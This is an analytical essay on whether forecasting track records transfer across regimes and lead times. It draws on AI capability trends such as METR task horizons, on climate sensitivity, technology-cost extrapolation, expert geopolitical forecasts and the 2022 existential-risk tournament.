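In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold each year and about 300,000-fold in total. They expected costs to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

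The growth slowed almost at once. The largest training run in their data was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, used only about twice as much computing power by OpenAI's figures, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than 500 times as much. A plan for 2020 based on the 2018 rate would therefore have been wrong by a factor of hundreds. Computing power was still growing very fast. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues looked at more systems over a longer period in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010.

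A later trend changed in the other direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score over time and found that they met in April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. By the end of 2025, a forecaster who extended the earlier line from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low, equal to a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

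Growth in METR's task time horizon also seems to have sped up. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Time for ten doublings, January 2026 tasks |
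|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.4 years |

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024, to roughly 12,300 hours, or about six years of full-time work. New models would reach that level in mid-2031 if the horizon kept doubling every 196 days, but in mid-2028 if it doubled every 89 days.

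The choice of tasks matters too, though less than the choice of starting year. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those for recent ones (by 55% for GPT-5), so the trend line became steeper. The unchanged figure of 196 days is also less reassuring than it looks, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one.

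Later revisions changed the horizons more than the doubling times. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's doubling times, with models up to April 2026 included, as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January figures.

METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often has few successful human attempts to go on. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The stable doubling time is reassuring for anyone extending the trend, but it doesn't help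 them decide which years to include. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong.

In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

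Progress may therefore follow different trends on different kinds of work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. That covers only four months at one company, but it is a reason not to assume that a forecaster who predicts test scores well will also predict well what AI does in a workplace.

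### Whether the climate responds the same way at 2 or 3 °C

The climate projections were scored over about 1 °C of warming. People planning for later this century need to know whether the climate will respond in the same way at 2 or 3 °C, but they can't learn that directly from the track record.

According to Hausfather and colleagues, the relation between forcing and warming should be constant as long as forcing changes slowly enough and the temperature of the deep ocean stays roughly constant. Earlier studies suggested that the twentieth century met these conditions. But the deep ocean is slowly warming, and as it does it will absorb less heat for a given surface temperature. The surface will then warm more for the same forcing than it has so far.

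The pattern of warming may change as well. In recent decades the eastern Pacific and parts of the Southern Ocean have warmed little or even cooled. Cool water there favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If those regions catch up, as most models project, the clouds will thin and the planet will become more sensitive to forcing. In *Accounting for Changing Temperature Patterns Increases Historical Estimates of Climate Sensitivity* (2018), Timothy Andrews and colleagues ran six climate models with the observed pattern of sea temperatures. The models were less sensitive under that pattern than under the one they produced in response to a long-term rise in carbon dioxide. So a model could match the record perfectly and still project too little warming later.

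Researchers can also double carbon dioxide in a model and then double it again. Jonah Bloch-Johnson and colleagues compared 14 models in *Climate Sensitivity Increases Under Higher CO2 Levels Due to Feedback Temperature Dependence* (2021), and in 13 of them the eventual warming per doubling rose as carbon dioxide increased. This probably matters less at 2 or 3 °C than at higher temperatures, because 3 °C is roughly the eventual warming from the first doubling. The models share many assumptions, so agreement among 13 of them is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be.

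Evidence from the distant past doesn't depend on those models in the same way. About three million years ago, the air contained roughly as much carbon dioxide as it did in the 2010s, and the IPCC's 2021 report estimates that the world was 2.5 to 4 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. That climate had thousands of years to adjust and had smaller ice sheets than today's, so it is a poor guide to how warm 2100 will be. It is more useful as a check on whether the eventual response to carbon dioxide is very different in a warmer world.

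In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from past climates, the instrumental record and the physics of individual processes. They estimated a 66% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 2.6 to 3.9 °C. None of this evidence suggests that the relation between forcing and global temperature will suddenly break down at 2 °C, but most of it suggests that the response will get somewhat stronger, which the track record alone would not have shown.

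### Whether regimes are drawn after the fact

A sceptic could object that anyone can find regimes in a noisy series by choosing where to divide it. Commentators made this mistake when they announced a pause in global warming after 1998. METR also chose the start years in its table (2019, 2023 and 2024), and Epoch AI picked April 2024 because it fitted the data best. A forecaster could excuse every miss by saying the regime had changed, and then no outcome could count against her method.

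The most recent AI results are particularly easy to misread. Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. METR's estimate of 12 hours fell to about 7 when it left out the public tasks, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

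Whether there is a break at all can depend on which models the data include. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying progress inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

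According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that growth during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

The objection is weaker when someone identifies a break before the decisive data arrive. Ziegler and colleagues raised the possibility of an acceleration in March 2025, when the best model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR later put that model's horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and doubling every seven months would have raised the best horizon to a little under two and a half hours by then. METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a range of about 3 to 12 hours. The estimates for these two models imply a doubling time of about 113 days. This is only one comparison, and the figure for Claude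 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain by almost a factor of two, but nobody chose the date of the break to fit Opus 4.5.

A known cause would also help, provided the timing fits. Epoch AI notes that the break it estimated roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, a preview of o1, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. That timing makes reasoning models a plausible cause but doesn't settle the matter. Forecasters could avoid much of this argument by writing down in advance which results would make them abandon a trend.

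Doubts about where a regime begins are no reason to be more confident in a forecast. If the acceleration since 2024 is real, the 196-day doubling time averages a slow period and a fast one, and may describe neither. If the acceleration is noise, the 89-day doubling time is too short. A forecaster who couldn't tell in early 2026 which was right would have needed a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031 for when the task time horizon would reach six years, even before allowing for any further change of speed.

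## Whether accuracy at short lead times carries over to long ones

AI forecasters can score their one-year forecasts every year, but people planning for mid-century need forecasts about 25 years ahead. Hardly any of those can be scored yet, so readers tend to judge a long-range forecast by the forecaster's short-range record, reasoning that someone who is usually right about next year is probably worth trusting about 2050.

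Inferring long-range accuracy from short-range accuracy works best if the same things cause errors at both lead times, and often they don't. A forecaster may miss next year's value because of a random event, such as a company releasing a model a month early. She may miss the value in 25 years because she got the yearly growth rate slightly wrong, an error that hardly shows after one year.

### How errors grow with lead time

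Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much each kind of error matters when extrapolating a trend in a technology's cost. They use the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. Their basic model is a random walk with drift, in which the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount *μ* (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's log cost.

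The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so she averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that average for *τ* years. If her estimate is *μ̂*, her error is

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \text{the sum of the next } \tau \text{ shocks}$$

Each future shock has variance *K*², so together they contribute *τK*². Her estimate of the drift averages *m* past shocks, which gives it a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending it for *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add up:

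$$\text{expected squared error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose one forecaster has 7 years of data and another has 50. METR's record of task time horizons, which starts with models from 2019, spans roughly 7 years, and the modern warming trend spans roughly 50. The last two columns of the table show the factor by which a forecast would typically be off, using *K* = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels.

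| Lead time | Squared error in units of *K*², 7 years of data | Squared error in units of *K*², 50 years of data | Typical miss for solar panels, 7 years of data | Typical miss for solar panels, 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 years | 8.6 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 24 | 12 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 25 years | 114 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The two forecasters are almost equally accurate at one year. At 25 years, the one with less data has three times the squared error of the other, and she typically misses by a factor of five rather than the other's two and a half. The error in her estimate of the drift accounts for only an eighth of her squared error at one year but more than three-quarters at 25.

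A short-range test therefore barely detects the error that dominates at long range. If the two forecasters made predictions for many equally noisy technologies with independent outcomes, each would need about 140 one-year forecasts before the gap between their scores reached two standard errors. With 25-year forecasts, each would need only about 16, but they would have to wait 25 years for the results.

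A forecaster usually has to estimate the noise as well as the drift, and one-year tests are better at revealing whether her ranges allow for error in the noise estimate. Farmer and Lafond show that her expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) when measured against her estimate of the noise than when measured against its true value, where *m* is the number of years of data. The factor is 1.5 with 7 years of data and 1.04 with 50, so a forecaster with a short record will give ranges that are too narrow unless she allows for it. Because the factor is the same at every lead time, enough one-year forecasts would reveal the problem.

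The formula doesn't apply to global temperature, because a hot El Niño year doesn't permanently raise later temperatures. With yearly noise of 0.1 °C and an autocorrelation of 0.15, extending a 50-year warming trend for another 25 years adds a statistical error of only about 0.06 °C if the underlying rate stays the same. The bigger risk is that forcing, or the climate's response to it, will change.

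### How trend forecasts did on past technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, milk and beer. For each one they picked a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to a tendency for costs that fell unusually fast one year to do so again the next. They added a parameter for the strength of this tendency, and the model fitted well at almost every lead time when they set it to 0.63. But they chose that value to match these same errors, and the average of the estimates from individual technologies was only 0.25.

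Using more years of data reduced the errors, at least up to 16 years, beyond which few of the technologies had long enough records. This suggests the trends were fairly stable. Some changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless.

These results are encouraging for extending a technology trend by a decade or so, but the choice of technologies makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would not last. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of those records end around 1972, just before the first oil crisis.

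At lead times beyond about 11 years, costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast. Few records are long enough to test this properly, but a one-year test would miss a bias that appears only after a decade.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this kind of forecast with Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to cumulative production rather than to time. Forecasts from the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is little extra evidence that a forecast is right.

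Farmer and Lafond's formula also assumes a constant drift. If the drift can change, as the speed of several AI trends has, errors at 25 years will probably be larger than those in the table.

### Accuracy and lead time on forecasting websites

Forecasters who use judgement can consider things that a trend line leaves out, so their errors needn't grow in the same way as a trend line's. They can also repeat a mistake for a long time. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

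*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that there are few public records of people making scored forecasts more than about a year ahead. It also found that forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a similar website, tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, used data from the same two websites to check whether accuracy falls with lead time. On a given question, forecasts were more accurate when people made them closer to the date of the answer. But when niplav compared different questions, those with longer lead times did not have clearly worse scores.

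Good scores on long-running questions don't show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones. People choose which questions to ask, and forecasters can easily score well on long-running questions about very unlikely events. A fairer comparison would have the same people forecast the same kind of event at several lead times.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored better overall than the other forecasters. In 1997 the researchers also asked 34 people about 40 possible changes to national borders, such as a secession in Sudan or a territorial change between Russia and Ukraine. Nine of the 34 counted as specialists because they said they had written about secession, civil war or border disputes.

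The table gives the results by lead time. Its last column shows the score for stating the true base rate every time.

| Subject | Lead time | Share that changed | Specialists | Others | Base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
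| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The proliferation specialists were still more accurate than the other forecasters at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the others had given 52% and 13%. The specialists weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere, since they were wrong 23% of the time when they put the chance above 50%, compared with 45% for the others.

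Border specialists had no advantage at any lead time. The Brier score also rose faster for borders, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of border changes. If so, how quickly accuracy declines depends on the subject as well as the forecaster.

Brier scores rose partly because longer questions are more uncertain, since more borders change in 25 years than in 5. Measuring skill against the base rate adjusts for this. By the rounded figures in the table, the proliferation specialists' skill fell from about 0.67 at 10 years to about 0.5 at 25. Skill on borders fell proportionally more, from about 0.36 to about 0.12 for both groups.

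Tetlock and colleagues think the results suggest that accuracy fades more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. That supports trusting people with good short-range records, but the evidence is weaker than a 25-year test would normally provide. The forecasters gave the chance of a change at any time within 5, 10 or 25 years, so someone who foresaw Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests could get credit for them in all three of her 1997 forecasts. All the changes of nuclear status involved just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and happened within 18 years of the forecast. The later years mostly tested whether people were right to expect no further changes.

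The groups were also small. People answered in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought the chance was 4% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. This rounding makes little difference to a Brier score, but it matters a great deal to someone planning for a rare catastrophe.

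The forecasters had about a minute per country, so they might have done better with more time. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give them a fair chance, and describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

A forecaster can also be right about the next five years and still extend the forecast badly. If the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, a 10% chance over 5 years implies 1 − 0.9² = 19% over 10 years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Raising a forecast more slowly can be reasonable if the forecaster has good reasons to expect the risk to fall.

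### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between the forecasts and 2022, so the specialists scored better at 10 and 25 years. Their better record does little to help a reader choose between the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years, because those forecasts are nearly the same.

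The specialists also earned their better scores by giving lower probabilities to a nuclear war that didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that such a war between 1997 and 2007 would have put the specialists behind. The ranking therefore depends on a single outcome, and the true risk could have been much higher or lower than either group thought.

The researchers estimated accuracy at longer lead times by fitting curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending them. On these curves, proliferation specialists would still do better at 100 years than someone who always said 50%, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Three lead times are very few for fitting such a curve, and always saying 50% is a poor strategy for rare events, so beating it shows little skill.

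### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to find out whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some questions had lead times of two or three years, and others ran to 2100.

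Experts and superforecasters disagreed a lot about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's estimate of human extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other. Their track records might help settle the disagreement.

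The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, as shown in the table by the average probabilities they gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
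| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

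On all these questions, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Such an overall score is a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust, because it combines good forecasts in one field with bad ones in another.

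Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat simple forecasts of either "no change" or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions suited those methods because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, though "no change" would have been a bad forecast for MATH.

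Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of "no change", but none that they beat the trend. Averaging also helped in the study by Tetlock and colleagues, especially at 25 years. But it can't remove a mistake that most people share, such as underestimating AI.

### Why short-range accuracy did not predict beliefs about 2100

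The institute then compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently expect more or less danger than the least accurate quarter. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

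This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to use track records to choose between 1% and 6%. But it doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long lead times. The institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, and no one knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are accurate.

Even if skill carries over perfectly from short lead times to long ones, forecasters' short-range accuracy can be uncorrelated with their long-range estimates. Suppose the best possible estimate of some long-range risk is 3%. The accurate forecasters all say 3%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 5%. Both groups average 3%, so the correlation is zero. A correlation would appear only if the less accurate forecasters mostly erred in the same direction. In this example, the sign of skill would be that accurate forecasters agree more closely with one another,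 although people can also agree because they share a mistake.

Luck in the short-range scores would also hide a real relationship. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects lasting differences between people. If the true correlation with skill is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could have missed a moderate relationship. We don't know the reliability, but it is unlikely to be very high with 38 questions whose outcomes have partly shared causes.

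The participants were also a select group. Eighty were chosen for their past accuracy, and the experts scored about as well as they did. It is harder to detect what skill correlates with when people differ little in skill. The institute might have found a stronger relationship among a wider range of people, though that relationship could have reflected general education rather than forecasting ability.

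The near-zero correlations are equally compatible with the pessimistic view. Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowing how fast AI models are improving. Predicting whether AI will cause human extinction also requires judging how such systems would behave and whether people could stop them, so someone could be very good at predicting benchmark scores but no better than average at predicting extinction.

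More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy on the questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. This comparison will directly test whether the same people do well at different lead times, although even the 2050 results will cover only 28 of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

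## Testing long-run forecasts before their dates arrive

People planning for 2050 need to know which forecasts to trust before then, so researchers have looked for earlier tests. They run climate models over past decades and use them to simulate volcanic eruptions and forecast the weather. They also ask AI forecasters which early events would change their minds. None of these tests directly measures accuracy in 2050, so each needs an argument linking its result to the long-run forecast.

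### Whether such tests can work

David Stainforth and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, Uncertainty and Decision-Support Relevance in Climate Predictions*, argued that nobody can verify long-range climate projections the way forecasters verify weather forecasts. A weather centre issues forecasts every day with much the same model, and the atmosphere keeps returning to broadly similar states, so the centre can measure its calibration and correct for its mistakes. A projection for 2100 describes a climate that no one has observed. Modellers also replace their models every few years, so by the time the outcome is known, nobody uses the model that made the projection. Stainforth and colleagues concluded that the spread of results across models is only a lower bound on the uncertainty that planners should allow for.

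In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argued for asking whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as projecting global temperature in 2050 to within 0.5 °C for given emissions. Asking whether evidence confirms the whole model makes little sense, because every climate model is wrong in some respects. To assess adequacy, researchers look for a test that the model would probably pass if it were adequate and probably fail if it were not.

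In terms of probability, the result of a test changes the odds that a model is adequate as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result if adequate})}{P(\text{result if inadequate})}$$

Suppose an adequate model would pass a test 95% of the time and an inadequate one 80% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a model is adequate should go up to only 54% if it passes, but down to 20% if it fails.

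This doesn't fully answer Stainforth, because someone still has to supply the 95% and the 80%. Weather forecasters can estimate such numbers from experience, but climate scientists have to rely on their understanding of which processes matter and whether those processes will work the same way in a warmer world. Parker thought it was hard to show that a good fit to past climate makes a model adequate for projecting the future.

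In a companion paper, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued more optimistically that models also gain support from independent evidence for their parts and from simulating many variables well. This is a good reason to trust projections of global temperature, which depend heavily on well-understood physics, but a weaker reason to trust projections of local rainfall.

Stainforth later joined Roman Frigg and Leonard Smith in criticising the UK's official 2009 projections, which gave probabilities for areas 25 km across up to the end of the century. Frigg, Smith and others also used simple equations to show that a tiny error in a model can make its probabilities badly misleading. Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that this argument relies on an analogy that fails for many of the questions climate modellers ask. Both sides have a point, since an error that ruins a forecast for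 one valley may hardly affect the global average.

### Hindcasts and tuning

The quickest test is a hindcast, which runs a model over a past period whose outcome was already known when the model was built. Hindcasts are not always independent of how the model was tuned, as Hausfather and colleagues note, and this weakens the test. Climate models can't simulate individual clouds, for example, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust the numbers in those formulas until the model's climate looks realistic.

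Modellers sometimes tune their models to past warming itself. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner (2020) described how their group in Hamburg lowered its model's climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) to about 3 °C so that the model would match the observed warming. This may well have improved the model, but it means the match is no longer evidence that the model is right.

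Even without deliberate tuning, models can match the past for different reasons. Jeffrey Kiehl found in 2007 that models with very different sensitivities all reproduced the warming of the twentieth century, because the more sensitive ones tended to be run with less forcing. Suppose one model warms by 2.5 °C for every 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing and is run with past forcing of 1.5 watts, while another warms by 1.5 °C for the same 3.7 watts and is run with past forcing of 2.5 watts. Both give 1.0 °C of past warming. If forcing later reaches 4.5 watts, the first gives 3.0 °C and the second 1.8 °C.

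A failed hindcast is more informative than a successful one, because modellers already know what happened and can adjust their models to match it. *Climate sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0* (Winton, Adcroft and colleagues, 2020) reports that the group's own model warmed too much over recent decades, and concludes that it is probably too sensitive to rising greenhouse gases. But *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the unusual pattern of ocean temperatures has slowed warming. If so, a model that warmed too fast in the past could still be right about the long run.

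### The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo

A large volcanic eruption lets scientists test a climate model against an event that nobody could have tuned it to match. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. James Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate (*"Acid Test" of Volcano-Climate Tie*).

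Hansen, Lacis and colleagues had already published a forecast in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992). They estimated from early data that the haze would be nearly twice as thick as after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, and ran the climate model they had used for their 1988 projections. The model forecast that strong cooling would begin in late 1991 and peak in late 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. The expected cooling was about 0.5 °C, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in *Science*.

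The surface cooled by up to 0.5 °C, reaching its lowest temperature in the autumn of 1992. *FIRE and MUD*, a collection of research on the eruption, puts the cooling at perhaps 0.4 °C over large parts of the Earth. The average peak cooling after the five largest eruptions since 1880 was only about 0.25 °C, so Hansen's team had done more than predict a repeat of past eruptions. Record warmth also returned by 1998.

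Hansen led a follow-up with Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), which describes what the model got wrong. The next two northern winters were about 0.4 °C warmer than forecast, and average cooling was somewhat weaker. The model's stratosphere also returned to normal too quickly. The team had assumed that the haze particles would shrink after a few months, as they had after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's grew for about a year.

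A good forecast of Pinatubo's cooling says less about long-run warming than it seems to. A simple model of the Earth's energy budget shows why:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = F(t) - \lambda T$$

Here *T* is the temperature change, *F* the forcing, *C* the heat capacity of the upper ocean and *λ* the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. Under a constant forcing, *T* settles at *F*/*λ*, so the eventual warming depends on *λ*. But if the forcing lasts only a year or two, the peak cooling depends mostly on *C* and on how much heat the planet has lost.

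Simulations suggest that peak cooling is roughly proportional to climate sensitivity raised to the power of 0.37. Doubling the sensitivity from 2 to 4 °C would increase peak cooling by only about 29%, for example from 0.40 to 0.52 °C. Ordinary year-to-year variation is nearly as large as that difference. Hansen's model passed the Pinatubo test even though its sensitivity of 4.2 °C was probably too high.

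Researchers can learn more by testing one process at a time. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so in climate models water vapour roughly doubles the warming from carbon dioxide. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002), checked whether this works in reverse. Water vapour fell by about 3% after the eruption, both in their model and in satellite measurements. They then ran the model with the water vapour feedback switched off.

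| Average cooling of the lower atmosphere, June 1991 to December 1995 | °C |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30 |
| Model with water-vapour feedback | 0.31 |
| Model without it | 0.19 |

Water vapour feedback made the modelled cooling about 60% larger and brought it close to the satellite measurements. Del Genio (2002), in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, thought the result made a substantial feedback likely under greenhouse warming too. Soden and colleagues acknowledge that another process, such as clouds, could in principle have amplified the cooling instead, but the measured drying is consistent with water vapour feedback. They held clouds fixed in their model, so they did not test how clouds respond to warming, which is the largest source of disagreement between models.

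In *Climate Forcing by the Volcanic Eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Revised edition* (2005), Douglass and Knox drew a very different conclusion from the same eruption. They calculated that the climate recovered within months and that feedbacks weakened the cooling. Wigley, Ammann and colleagues (2005) replied that the analysis was flawed, and pointed out that it implied only about 0.6 °C of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Nobody can tune a model in advance to data from a natural experiment, but scientists still need a model to interpret the data.

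### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint uses disagreement between models to narrow the range of projected warming. Researchers choose a quantity they can observe now, such as the cooling after a volcanic eruption, and calculate it in many models. If the models with larger values also warm more in the long run, they fit a line through the results. They then measure the same quantity in the real world and read the expected warming off the line.

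In 2010, Frida Bender and colleagues used the Pinatubo eruption to estimate climate sensitivity. Across nine models, they found that the cooling relative to the change in reflected sunlight was related to climate sensitivity, and from this they estimated a sensitivity of 1.7 to 4.1 °C. *The Climate Response to the Mt. Pinatubo Eruption Does Not Constrain Climate Sensitivity* (Pauling, Bitz and Armour, 2023) repeated the analysis with newer models and 543 runs instead of 23, and the relation disappeared. Runs of a single model varied so much that the original relation could have arisen by chance. Feedbacks after an eruption also appear to differ from those under rising carbon dioxide.

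Chance correlations are easy to find because there are only a few dozen climate models and thousands of quantities to measure in each. Someone who tests 100 quantities unrelated to future warming should expect about five to show a statistically significant correlation with it at the 5% level. Many models also share code, so they are not independent of one another.

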